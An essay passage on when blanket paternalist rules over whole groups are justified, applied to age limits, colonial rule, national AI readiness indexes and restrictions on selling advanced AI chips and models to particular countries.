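Without a curfew, the city respects women's and men's choices equally, but women suffer four times as many injuries. A curfew for women protects both equally, but it denies only women the right to decide which risks to take. A curfew for everyone treats women and men equally in both ways, but it keeps 20,000 people indoors. Midtgaard and Pedersen also think that selective policies can sometimes fail to respect the people they leave out. A curfew for women, for example, might show no concern for the ten men who are injured.

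The city could instead run a late bus that women may use if they wish, or arrest the robbers. The dilemma is as hard as it looks only if such measures are unavailable or do not work, and a government that goes straight to the curfew has not shown that.

In practice, a paternalist restriction may fail to protect the people it covers, leaving them with neither equal protection nor equal respect. Human Rights Watch found that rules limiting women's freedom to travel in the Middle East and North Africa, often defended as protecting women, are demeaning and expose them to domestic violence. Women also reported that men had used the rules to extort money from them or punish them.

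The Punjab law is another example. Peasants faced a danger from moneylenders that richer landowners mostly did not, so leaving everyone free to sell would have produced very unequal losses. But the government could have let each peasant choose whether to register his land as protected, so that those who wanted to sell could decline. Some peasants would have chosen badly, and a hard paternalist would count that against the scheme. It would still have offered protection to people at greater risk without treating all of them as unable to judge that risk.

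### Age limits

Minimum-age laws are the best case for a blanket rule that restricts only some people. According to Scott (2024), American law limits minors' power to make binding contracts and allows curfews that apply only to them. These restrictions are meant to protect children from their own bad judgment and from adults who might take advantage of it. Few people think such laws are unjust, even though they restrict some competent teenagers.

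A paternalist rule may cover all children partly because everybody passes through childhood. A law that treats a boy of fifteen and a man of fifty differently at any moment still treats them the same over their whole lives. Another reason is that the rule stops applying to each person on a fixed date. If someone is ready to vote at fifteen and the law makes her wait until eighteen, she loses three years, but she knows when the wait will end. Naoroji, who lived to be 91, could vote and sit in Parliament while he lived in London, but he would not have gained a vote for the government of India at any age.

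It also helps that the people who make the rules once lived under them. They know what it is like to be sixteen, and many of them have children. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because legislators will never be sixteen again. If they raise the voting age from eighteen to twenty-one, they deny others three years of voting that they had themselves. Nor does having been in the same position guarantee sympathy, since senior pupils who bully new ones were once new too.

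Yet competent minors have a complaint against age limits, which are practical to administer but prevent anyone from assessing the individual child (*The Limits of Sexual Autonomy for Minors*). American law partly meets this complaint because it includes standards, which leave room for judgment, as well as rules such as minimum ages, a mixture Todres (2023) calls inconsistent. Scott mentions one such standard, the mature minor doctrine, under which a sufficiently mature minor can consent to medical treatment.

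Godwin (2020) strengthens the complaint in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* by imagining two adults, Abby and Betsy, and two children, Cathy and Dorothy, who all eat badly enough to endanger their health. Mild coercion would make any of them change, but Betsy and Dorothy have enough self-control to change after reading a web page, while Abby and Cathy do not. If capacity is what matters, we should coerce Abby and Cathy and leave Betsy and Dorothy alone. But many people would coerce one or both children and neither adult. They usually explain this by saying that children lack capacities that adults have, which is false in this case.

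Godwin also shows that paternalism toward a capable person can fail by its own standard. In one example, an official wants three townspeople to give up sugar because they are at risk of diabetes. One of them would weigh the evidence, decide to stop and do so unaided. Forcing him would humiliate him without improving his health, so it would leave him worse off. This adds an argument to the group-heterogeneity objection that holds even against someone who accepts hard paternalism. The argument does not cover every competent person, because some would weigh the same evidence and keep eating sugar.

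Pedersen, in *For the Greater Individual and Social Good*, offers two reasons to restrict young people that do not depend on their being incompetent. The first is that they have more to lose. If a head injury reduces the value of each remaining year of life by a fifth, a twenty-year-old with 60 years left loses the equivalent of 12 good years, and a seventy-year-old with 15 left loses 3. So a helmet law does more for the younger rider, however competent both are.

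On its own, this argument favours privileged people. A well-off twenty-year-old may have 60 years left and a poor one only 40, so the well-off one gains more from protection. Pedersen's second argument counters this by giving extra weight to people who have had less. It also favours the young, since a young person who dies or is badly hurt has had fewer years of life than an old one. Together, the arguments support more paternalism toward the young without necessarily favouring the rich.

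Both arguments allow others to restrict a competent minor even though she can decide for herself, and many liberals will reject them for that reason. Pedersen replies that even soft paternalists consider the stakes, since they require a more fully voluntary choice before they let someone risk a great deal. But this only raises the standard the minor has to meet, and a soft paternalist must still leave her alone if she meets it.

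Indians were poorer than Britons and died much younger, so under the second argument they had a stronger claim to help. That is a good reason to build drains and relieve famines. It could perhaps justify a particular restriction that greatly reduced early deaths, but it does not show that an imperial official should decide everything else for them. Colonial rule also differed from age limits because every adult has already lived under the limits imposed on the young, while no Englishman had lived as a colonial subject.

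### Six conditions for a blanket rule

These cases suggest six conditions that a paternalist rule over a population might have to meet:

1. The people under the rule have authorised it, in a vote that counts them equally.
2. The rule applies on the same terms to the people who make it.
3. It ends on a fixed date, or at a fixed point in each person's life.
4. Anyone under it can ask for an individual test and be released by passing.
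5. Someone other than the ruler judges whether the rule is still needed and who has passed.
6. The ruler gains nothing by continuing it.

The first condition is that most of the people a rule covers are willing to be bound by it, which is what the willing majority view got right. Mill would have rejected this condition for peoples he considered immature, because he thought they could not yet judge what would improve them. A strict opponent of paternalism would call it too weak, since the rule would still bind a libertarian who never agreed to it. The condition cannot apply to small children.

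Turner's argument and Midtgaard and Pedersen's both support equal scope, but some people who care about disadvantaged groups criticize it. Bengtson and Pedersen argue that refusing to help such a group can itself be disrespectful, because it neglects its members' interests. Midtgaard, in *Self-Respect Paternalism*, holds that paternalism which responds to a person's lack of proper self-respect need not be insulting overall. On that view, a measure aimed only at people society has taught to think little of themselves might be acceptable. These are reasons to allow exceptions, but the people a measure would single out should have a say in whether an exception is made for them.

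Mill would also have refused to set an end date, because he tied the end of despotism to a people's improvement, which has no fixed schedule. Someone who considers only capacity might agree with him. But an end date matters most when the people making a rule don't have to obey it themselves. Seat-belt laws have no end date and don't need one, because legislators must obey them too.

An individual test protects competent people from a rule that does not fit them. Carter would object to officials examining people's capacities, and Turner would worry about stigma. A voluntary test meets much of their concern, because people who prefer to keep their distance from the state can decline it. The test must also put little burden on applicants and, unlike Canada's, must not require them to leave their people.

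An independent judge matters because rulers who assess their own work tend to conclude that it needs more time. Mill would have doubted that outsiders knew enough, and he preferred experienced administrators. The League of Nations' Mandates Commission shows that outside review is possible but achieves little if the reviewer has no power over the ruler.

The last condition should bar the ruler from profiting by finding people incompetent. A ban on all gain would rule out paid guardians and salaried teachers. Frederick Lugard, a British colonial governor, defended a very different principle in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922), which argued that European rule could benefit Africans and Europeans together. Someone who judges only by results could accept that. But when a ruler's income depends on his subjects' supposed incapacity, his opinion of that incapacity is very weak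 evidence.

| Condition | Water fluoridation by an elected council | A minimum voting age of 18 | British rule in India around 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised by those under it | Yes, though a minority may object | No, since children have no vote | No |
| Same terms for the rule-makers | Yes, if they drink the same water | Over a lifetime, unless the age changes | No |
| Fixed end | No, but voters can end it | Yes, the eighteenth birthday | No |
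| Individual test | No, but residents can filter or buy water | No | For government posts, not for a share in choosing the government |
| Independent judge | Partly, through courts and outside researchers | Hardly needed, because the calendar decides | No |
| No gain from continuing | Mostly | Not entirely, since older voters keep more influence | No |

Neither fluoridation nor the voting age meets all six conditions, so they cannot all be necessary. Each rule compensates for the conditions it fails to meet. Someone who objects to fluoride cannot exempt herself by passing a test, but she can vote against the council and buy a filter. A seventeen-year-old cannot vote, but she will be able to next year, regardless of what any official thinks of her. Subjects in India could neither remove the government nor count on a known date when their status would change.

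The voting age is also only partly paternalist. Its main purpose is to protect other people from ill-judged votes, and a competent seventeen-year-old can fairly ask for evidence that her vote would be ill-judged. Austria has let sixteen-year-olds vote since 2007.

These conditions apply to more than empire, though a defender of empire may suspect that someone chose them to condemn it. They also count against some accepted practices, such as age limits with no exceptions for the competent, but not against guardianship for a man with severe dementia, since a court examines him first and can replace a guardian who steals from him.

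The conditions also distinguish between colonial governments. In 1934 the US Congress offered the Philippines independence after a ten-year transition, and the Philippine legislature, which had refused an earlier offer, accepted. The Americans had their own interest in the arrangement, since their farmers wanted protection from Philippine sugar, and the Filipino electorate was still limited to literate men. Even so, an elected body had agreed to the terms, and everyone knew roughly when foreign rule would end. Despite a Japanese invasion, the United States kept its promise, and the Philippines became independent on 4 July 1946.

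## What national AI readiness scores measure

In 1931 the League of Nations had to judge whether Iraq was ready for independence. Several organisations now score nearly every country's readiness for artificial intelligence (AI). These scores don't give anyone the power to rule a country, and the organisations mostly want governments to use them as a checklist. But other people read a low score as a judgment of a whole population, and whether that is fair depends on what goes into the score.

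### The IMF's index

The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a note on method, explains how its staff scored 174 economies as of 2023. They grouped existing statistics, or indicators, into four dimensions. On each indicator, the country at the bottom got 0, the country at the top got 1, and the rest fell proportionally in between. For example, if internet users ranged from 10 to 100 per 100 inhabitants, a country with 55 would get 0.5. A dimension's score is the simple average of its indicators, and the overall score is the simple average of the four dimensions.

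The note's table has 29 entries. Each dimension makes up a quarter of the score regardless of how many entries it has, so an entry has more weight in a dimension with fewer entries.

| Dimension | Examples | Entries | Weight of each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Internet users, cost of access, reliable post | 10 | 2.5% |
| Human capital and labour market policies | Schooling, digital skills, flexible wages | 11 | 2.3% |
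| Innovation and economic integration | Research spending, bank credit, tariffs | 6 | 4.2% |
| Regulation and ethics | Adaptable law, effective and accountable government | 2 | 12.5% |

A country's average tariff has nearly twice the weight of its workers' digital skills. The two entries on regulation have the most weight, even if one counts the second as two separate indicators. Both come from surveys of people's perceptions, as do eight others. Only one of the 29 entries mentions AI, and it concerns research and patents. Most of the others could predict the spread of online shopping equally well.

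The IMF's staff made the index this broad because they wanted to measure readiness to adopt AI rather than to invent it, and they admit that nobody is yet certain which institutions an economy needs for that. The index therefore has no pass mark. A score of 0.32 only shows where a country falls between the best and worst performers in the sample. If the leading countries install more broadband, a country where nothing has changed gets a lower score.

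Like the League's tests, the index mostly measures societies. A few entries, such as literacy and years of schooling, average data about individuals. None of the 29 entries measures whether people can use AI well or judge its answers, such as whether a farmer would notice that a chatbot had recommended the wrong dose of pesticide.

On the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). Individual countries' scores overlap more than these averages suggest. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, on an Indian government website, lists Singapore at 0.80, China at 0.63, India at 0.49 and Bangladesh at 0.38. The IMF classes China as an emerging market, but its score is much closer to the average for advanced economies.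 The website also reported that India ranked 72nd, although the IMF's note recommends the index for "identifying areas for improvement rather than being used for ranking purposes".

### The Oxford Insights index

Oxford Insights, a consultancy, publishes an index that scores governments' AI readiness out of 100. In the latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) score 195 countries on 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, adoption in the public sector, the development and spread of AI in the economy, and resilience. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while this one measures how far it can use AI to benefit the public. The United States came first with 88.36, followed by France with 80.81 and the United Kingdom with 77.75.

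Both questions are about governments, and an efficient ministry can serve people who have never used a computer.

A country's rank also depends on what the researchers can find out. China was 23rd in the 2024 edition. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported it as sixth in the results published in December 2025, and it was eighth in the revised version of January 2026. These changes are not evidence that Chinese people became more or less able. Iida and colleagues think that China's true position is probably higher, because outsiders cannot see much of what its government does. In August 2026 Oxford Insights explained why it was inviting governments to submit evidence themselves. Submissions may fill some gaps, but they could also help governments that have staff to spare for writing them.

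A country can score high on policy and much lower on other measures. Egypt scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, the same as the United Kingdom, but ranked 51st overall, according to iAfrica's *Egypt Tops Africa in Oxford Insights’ 2025 Government AI Readiness Index*. The Philippines' scores ranged from 84.5 for policy capacity to 42.46 for development and diffusion, according to Context.ph (2026). The plain average of its six group scores is about 62, but its published total was 57.76, so the groups evidently did not all have equal weight. The 2024 edition had only three groups and weighted them equally, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*.

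France shows how much a government's readiness score can differ from its employees' use of AI. In a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, published in February 2026, France came last for the use of AI in government, while Saudi Arabia, Singapore and India led. The News International's *Which countries are worst and best in public sector AI race?* reports that nearly 45 per cent of the French respondents said they never used AI at work.

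That survey asks individuals, but it does not test their judgment either. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* lists enthusiasm for AI as one of the survey's five measures, so an official who has tried a tool and sensibly decided against it lowers her country's score. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the survey. Apolitical (2026) reports that 5,000 public servants in 26 countries took its AI readiness check in 2025. This kind of check is closer to a test of individuals, but people who choose to take it may be unusually interested in AI.

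### Disagreement between indexes

Different indexes often rank the same country differently, which suggests that AI readiness is not one well-defined property. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven indexes and found an average correlation of only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart and China's were 31 apart, while those of the United States differed by only four.

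Some of this disagreement is harmless. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides most indexes into those that measure national capacity and those that measure governance, ethics and democratic values, and a country can have many AI companies without protecting rights well. Levy Yeyati adds that the indexes cover different countries and years. Yet even their measures of innovation and research, which should agree, had an average correlation of only 0.58.

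The IMF's index and an earlier edition of Oxford's had a correlation of 0.93. This agreement is weaker evidence that either is accurate than it looks, because both give a lot of weight to digital infrastructure and effective administration and so may be measuring the same general strengths.

The Global Index on Responsible AI measures how well countries protect human rights as AI spreads. Its second edition covers 135 countries, whose average score is about 35 out of 100, according to Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The researchers found evidence that governments were carrying out their active policies in 55 per cent of cases, and in 45 per cent in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The gap is modest, and if weak safeguards proved that a country was unready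 for AI, many rich countries would be unready too.

Critics have also objected to ranking itself. Chatham House (2023) argued that "readiness" is an ambiguous concept that researchers can measure only through inconsistent proxies, and that many states had made a higher rank a policy goal. Levy Yeyati calls this investing for the index. A government can publish a strategy much faster than it can train teachers, and he fears that poor countries will spend scarce money on whatever the index makers count. The Pioneer's *Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India* argues that AI changes who makes decisions and who answers for them when they go wrong, so governments do not accumulate it the way they accumulate foreign currency.

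### Differences inside the averages

AI use differs widely between regions, but a person's region is a poor guide to whether they use AI. Brookings cites a Microsoft report for the second half of 2025, in which 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. So about three-quarters of working-age people in the supposedly ready North did not use them. Brookings also puts the South's share of world population at 88 per cent. If the working-age share of the population is similar in both regions, about four in five of the world's AI users live in the South.

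AI use varies within countries as well as between them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in September 2025 that Indians used Claude only about a quarter as much as expected from their share of the world's working-age population. It also found wide variation between American states, with use in Utah almost four times the level expected from its share of the American working-age population. Early that year, the Pew Research Center found that about a third of American adults had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, but fewer than one in five of those with no education beyond high school had.

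The gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT has narrowed quickly. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) sorted users by whether their first names were typically male or female. The share with female names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to slightly over half by mid-2025. Women's ability cannot have changed that much in eighteen months, so the earlier gap was poor evidence about their ability. The figure is global, though, and the gap may persist in many countries.

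In low-income countries, the obstacles are often money and electricity. Vota (2026), in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 81 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa have mobile broadband coverage but only 30 per cent use the internet. Mobile data there costs 20 per cent of income per head, compared with 1 per cent in North America. People who cannot afford a connection may be perfectly capable of using the services it would provide.

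These figures all count users, but someone can use AI every day and believe everything it produces. Surveys of trust and literacy come a little closer to measuring judgment, and their results are the reverse of what one might expect from the IMF's averages. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more likely to report some training in AI (about half, compared with a third) and rated their own knowledge of it more highly.

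This does not prove that people in emerging economies judge AI better. The respondents rated themselves, an online survey misses people without internet access, and people who trust AI may trust it too much. A better test would give people a mix of correct and incorrect AI answers and record which ones they accept. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development plans to use its 2029 international school assessment to test how well fifteen-year-olds evaluate media and AI content. Most countries do not yet have a comparable test for adults.

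Countries within the Global South also differ greatly from one another. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a Fudan University report published in July, argues against treating them as a single category. It sorts them into four types, based on what each government wants from AI and on capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions. Most African Union members put development first. South-East Asian states, as a group, balance their own needs against outside rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seek technological autonomy. Pacific and Caribbean island states work mainly through international bodies.

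Asking what a country wants improves on the indexes, because it is hard to tell from an index whether people lack something or have refused it. Brookings describes Māori communities in New Zealand that declined to join projects for adding under-represented languages to AI systems because they distrusted technology companies' commercial use of their knowledge. They are working out their own rules for their data. A researcher counting data sets would record less data, and the count would not show that the communities had made a considered decision. But the four types are still averages. South-East Asia, for example, includes both Singapore, which has one of the IMF's highest scores, and Myanmar.

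National governments also vary internally. The World Bank's survey of 60 economies, *How are governments using AI?*, found innovation at all income levels, much of it informal and limited to individual tasks. In October 2026, Oxford Insights proposed a separate index for cities, based on a study of Abu Dhabi (*Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework*, 2026).

### From a low score to a decision

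The makers of the indexes mostly recommend investment. Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, advises emerging and developing economies to build digital infrastructure and train workers, and richer countries to expand social protection, train workers, promote innovation and strengthen regulation. Brookings draws a similar lesson from the IMF's averages and wants countries of the South to pool computing power and share data. Cai and Guan call for international finance so that governments can evaluate AI models and regulate what they buy.

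The data support this recommendation fairly well if one looks at the separate indicators. A country's figures for internet prices and schooling give some idea of whether it needs cables or teachers, which an overall score of 0.32 does not. These figures still don't show which investment would do the most good, or whether the country would rather spend the money on clinics.

Other commentators base warnings on the scores. Vota calls the whole Global South "not ready" in his title and supports this with the three group averages. TelecomLive's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* treats India's 27th place in the Oxford index as a sobering check, even though a Stanford University index ranks the country among the world's top three AI ecosystems.

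Vota is mainly warning aid workers, reasonably, not to launch projects that will collapse for lack of power or money, and he wants to build local capacity. But he also criticises the IMF's index for hiding differences between town and country, men and women, and rich and poor. That criticism applies even more to a verdict on most of humanity. He reports that 48 per cent of countries scored zero on national AI policies, which is puzzling, because none of the 29 entries in the IMF's table records whether a country has such a policy.

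A delay makes sense for a particular project in a particular place. Suppose a ministry is considering an AI tutor for 1,000 schools, of which 220 have electricity. Launching it everywhere would waste money on the 780 schools without power, but the other 220 would miss out if the ministry postponed the whole project. The ministry can find out which schools have power, and then it has no use for the national average. Weak courts or regulators can also justify waiting, for instance before letting software decide who receives welfare payments, because a mistaken refusal harms people who have no way to appeal. A country's own government is exercising judgment if it decides to wait for that reason, though others might take a low score as evidence that it lacks such judgment.

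None of these papers proposes that outsiders should decide for a low-scoring country. Iida and colleagues write that "there are a number of unique paths towards AI readiness", and leave governments to choose among them. Taking that choice away would require evidence that the country's people could not make it adequately and that an outsider would make it better, and the indexes contain no evidence of either. A health minister in a country with slow internet and few engineers may understand very well which AI tools her hospitals can use, and she knows more than the IMF about what her patients would accept.

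## Withholding advanced AI from whole countries

In January 2025 the United States announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. AI companies also publish lists of supported countries, and people elsewhere cannot sign up for their models. Withholding AI from a country interferes with it much less than governing it would, because the country keeps its parliament and courts. But such a restriction still treats everyone in the country alike, affecting hospitals and universities as well as governments and criminals.

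### Three kinds of reason

Suppose a company refuses to sell a powerful AI model to anyone in a certain country, including a doctor who wants it to help her read scans. Her best objection depends on the company's reason for refusing.

The company may think that people in her country would trust the model too readily and come to harm. She can answer this paternalist reason as Naoroji might have, by pointing out that it is untrue of her because she knows how to check the model's answers.

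The company may instead fear that someone in the country would use the model to attack hospitals abroad. Her competence does not answer this concern about harm to others, and may even count against her, because a competent person can do more damage. She has to argue that she is harmless and that the company is denying her the model because of other people's intentions.

A company may also withhold a model from a country for commercial or strategic reasons. It may expect too little profit there, or its government may want to keep a rival country behind. Passing a test of ability or character would not help a doctor in that country get access, since it would not make her more profitable to serve. If the aim is to hold her country back, the good use she would make of the model is part of the reason for refusing it. She can complain that a foreign government is putting its own advantage before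 her patients, but not that it has misjudged her.

It is also less clear that anyone is interfering with her. A government interferes with both buyer and seller when it forbids a sale they both want, but a shop does not interfere with people by not opening a branch in their town. A company's refusal to sell comes closer to interference when only two or three companies sell anything comparable.

When the danger is to others, a blanket rule can stop attackers whom individual checks would miss, but it also excludes many more harmless people. Suppose 10 million people in the doctor's country would use the model, 100 of them for a serious attack. A check that is right about 99 per cent of harmless people and 99 per cent of attackers would let one attacker through and turn away about 100,000 harmless people. Banning the whole country would stop that one attacker, but it would take the model away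 from another 9.9 million harmless people. That might be worth it if he could start a pandemic, but not if he could only rob a few bank accounts.

A ban also needs evidence specific to this country. If attackers are equally common in the company's own country, and 100 million people use the model there, the same check lets ten attackers through.

### The chip rule of January 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened controls on exporting advanced chips in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It also added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Canada and Japan, were exempt from the limits. About 120 countries faced a cap. Adversaries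 such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips.

Through the end of 2027, the basic cap for each country in the middle group was a total of roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time. It did not vary with population, so it allowed one chip for every eight people in Iceland and one for every 29,000 in India. Small orders did not count against the cap, and companies that met the Bureau's security standards could buy many more chips.

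The Biden administration called the measures "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. One of the officials' worries was that chips would reach China through third countries. These reasons concern strategy and harm to others. Nobody defended the cap as good for the countries under it, so it was not paternalist.

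The groups did not match countries' readiness either. Singapore, which has one of the highest scores on the IMF's index, was in the middle group with Israel, Switzerland and Poland. The Federal Register (2025) summary shows that the Bureau was instead judging security and foreign policy concerns. It describes exports to end users in "destinations" that raise no such concerns, so a buyer's standing depended partly on its location.

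A university in Nairobi could have objected that it did not intend to resell anything to China. The rule partly met this objection by letting buyers place small orders or apply for approval. But the university's researchers would still have had to keep their orders small or get permission, while similar researchers in Oslo would not.

The European Commission protested on the day of the announcement, because the rule split the European Union's members between the first two groups. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security now said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

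These reasons all concern American interests. The Bureau did not say that the capped countries had any claim to the chips, or that it had misjudged anyone in them. Its remark about status still shows that a ranking can offend people even when it is not based on their abilities.

The Bureau promised a replacement rule. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the older chip controls stayed in force and that new guidance focused on a smaller group of countries, including China. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

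That offer makes it hard to believe that danger was the only reason for the restrictions, since taking a quarter of the price does not make a chip safer. A defender can reply that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese companies dependent on an American supplier, though that dependence is also a strategic aim.

### Lists of supported countries

OpenAI and Anthropic each list the countries where people may use their services. The lists cover most of the world but leave out mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restriction to companies more than half owned by firms from places it does not support, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law, for example, can force a company to share data or work with the intelligence services.

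A law that binds every company in a country is a better reason to withhold advanced AI than an inference from what its people are like on average. An honest engineer there cannot object that she is more honest than most of her colleagues, because she might have to obey an official anyway. The argument is much weaker for a schoolteacher in Chengdu who wants help with lesson plans and has no secrets worth demanding. An AI company could let her use a basic service while refusing a Chinese defence contractor, though it would then need a way to tell such customers apart.

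Her own government also blocks many foreign services and requires providers of public chatbots to register with it. Even if Anthropic added China to its list, she might still be unable to use the model.

Italy is a rare case in which an authority cited people's own good as a reason for restricting AI. In March 2023 its data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order was mainly about privacy law, but the regulator also objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages and could give children unsuitable answers. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. The concern about children was paternalist, and adults lost access too because ChatGPT had no age check to tell them apart from children.

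An Italian adult could have complained that the restriction should not apply to her. When the service returned, it asked users to confirm their age. This was a very weak test of individuals, but it addressed her complaint. She could also challenge the regulator in an Italian court or vote for a party that would change the law. A user in an unsupported country has neither option against a company in San Francisco.

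### Checking users one at a time

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations to verify their identity before they could build products with its most advanced models. Someone from the organisation had to show a government ID from a country OpenAI supported. Such a check on individuals can bring back the country rule, because an Iranian researcher at a German university might fail it over her passport even though OpenAI supports Germany.

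Companies have also released some models to selected organisations first. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. That September, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before opening it to paying users. It kept the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

| Restriction | What the reviewer examines | Who decides | Appeal |
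|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a country's chips | The country and its relations with the United States | The US government | None, apart from comments and diplomacy |
| Licence for one chip order | The buyer and the intended use | The US government | The seller can appeal within the Commerce Department |
| List of supported countries | Where the user is, and sometimes who owns the company | The AI company | Whatever the company offers |
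| Identity check | Documents and organisation | The AI company | Whatever the company offers |
| Limited release | The organisation and its work | The AI company | Whatever the company offers |

The checks on buyers and users at least collect evidence about each person or organisation, which suits restrictions meant to prevent harm to others. They can also be stricter where the danger is greater, so a company can let almost anyone use a model to write letters but only a few people use it to break into computers.

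But reviewers find some applicants easier to judge than others, as Scholes's employer did with foreign colleges. A reviewer in California has probably heard of a large American bank but not of a regional hospital in Ghana, and she may reject the hospital because she cannot tell whether its letterhead is genuine.

A hospital can benefit from a limited release without having access itself. If the company that makes its software gets early access, finds a flaw and publishes a fix, every customer can install it. This is a good reason to give software makers access first and to accept that most people, including most Americans, are left out for a time. The reason becomes less convincing the longer the release stays limited. A limited release also does little for a hospital that uses locally written software if nobody with access is examining it.

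### The argument from weak institutions

Insiders as well as outsiders argue for special caution about poorer countries. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI able to match people at most valuable work would be especially dangerous in those countries. Cecil Abungu and one co-author belong to the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety. The paper discusses more than 130 countries, excluding China and Singapore.

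Some of the weaknesses they describe belong to institutions. Many of these countries lack data protection laws or do not enforce them, courts are often corrupt, and civil society organisations are short of money or under government control. A government could use AI to track, censor and threaten its critics, who might find no judge willing to stop it. Armed groups could also get AI weapons from foreign backers, as the warring sides in Sudan reportedly got drones.

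Other weaknesses belong to individuals. Abungu and colleagues point to higher trust in AI outside rich countries, an adult literacy rate of 66 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa in 2020, and evidence that less educated people are more likely to believe false claims about science. They think people may be easier to manipulate for similar reasons.

This part of the argument depends on averages, and the evidence about schooling concerns misinformation in general rather than conversations with an AI model. This is a reason to test whether models mislead inexperienced users, and to warn those users. It would not justify denying a Nigerian statistician access to the model, and the paper does not propose that.

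The institutional part of the argument is stronger, but it supports refusing particular buyers rather than a whole country. If the danger is that the secret police will use AI to identify protesters, a supplier can refuse to supply the secret police. Refusing the whole country would protect protesters from one tool but also deny it to the lawyers who defend them. The government might get around the ban by running an openly published model on its own computers, but the lawyers probably could not afford to do the same.

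Myanmar gives the argument some historical support. Abungu and colleagues recall that less than 1 per cent of its population was online in 2011 and about 44 per cent by 2020. They add that people there used social media to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence. Most victims had not spread the hatred, so the reason for acting was to prevent harm to others. Facebook, the main platform, had very few moderators who could read Burmese. It could have hired more, or grown more slowly until it had, without declaring the people of Myanmar unready for the internet.

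Withholding a model from a vulnerable country may not protect the country either. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in software used by a bank in Frankfurt and a hospital in Kampala. The bank can repair its copy in 3 days, but the hospital needs 60. The company waits 30 days and then releases the model everywhere except Uganda. For the next 30 days, attackers elsewhere can use the model to find the flaw in the hospital's software, while the hospital's engineers cannot.

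The hospital's weakness is a good reason to wait 60 days everywhere, or to pay for faster repairs in Kampala. A company that tests only whether rich countries can cope with a release has not shown that the release is safe. In this example, weak institutions in one country justify restricting users in the others.

### Participation and consent

Abungu and colleagues urge everyone who cares about people in these countries to use whatever means they have to influence how companies develop highly capable AI. An earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), explains why some of those countries may have such means. It rejects the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter for preventing an AI catastrophe.

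They give four reasons. Developers may train powerful models in data centres in countries such as India and Singapore. Workers in some of these countries rate models' answers, and developers use the ratings to improve the models. Programmers there can modify openly published models, possibly making them more dangerous. And developing countries have shaped international agreements before, for example by insisting that public health mattered more than drug patents.

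On this view, a government in the Global South may itself have to restrict AI, by refusing to host dangerous training or by supervising what local companies do with published models. Outsiders who want its cooperation have a practical reason to let it help write the rules. But this influence is very uneven. India can use its data centres and market as leverage, while Chad has much less to offer. If a country gets a say only because it could cause trouble, the weakest countries will have the least say, although the argument from weak institutions implies that they have the most to lose.

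Many governments are also trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, describe an Indian scheme that gives start-ups and researchers subsidised use of about 18,000 chips, and a South African centre that shares computing power with neighbouring countries. More than thirty institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean are supplying data for a regional language model, LatAm-GPT, under licences that usually leave them in control of the data. Local models may suit local languages better, and they are harder for a foreign government to switch off.

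These projects do not make a country independent. Sharma and Munga note that Brazil's public supercomputer relies on foreign companies for chips and technical support, and that few countries could afford a scheme like India's. The American cap of 50,000 chips would not have closed the Indian scheme, which was much smaller, but it would have affected plans to expand.

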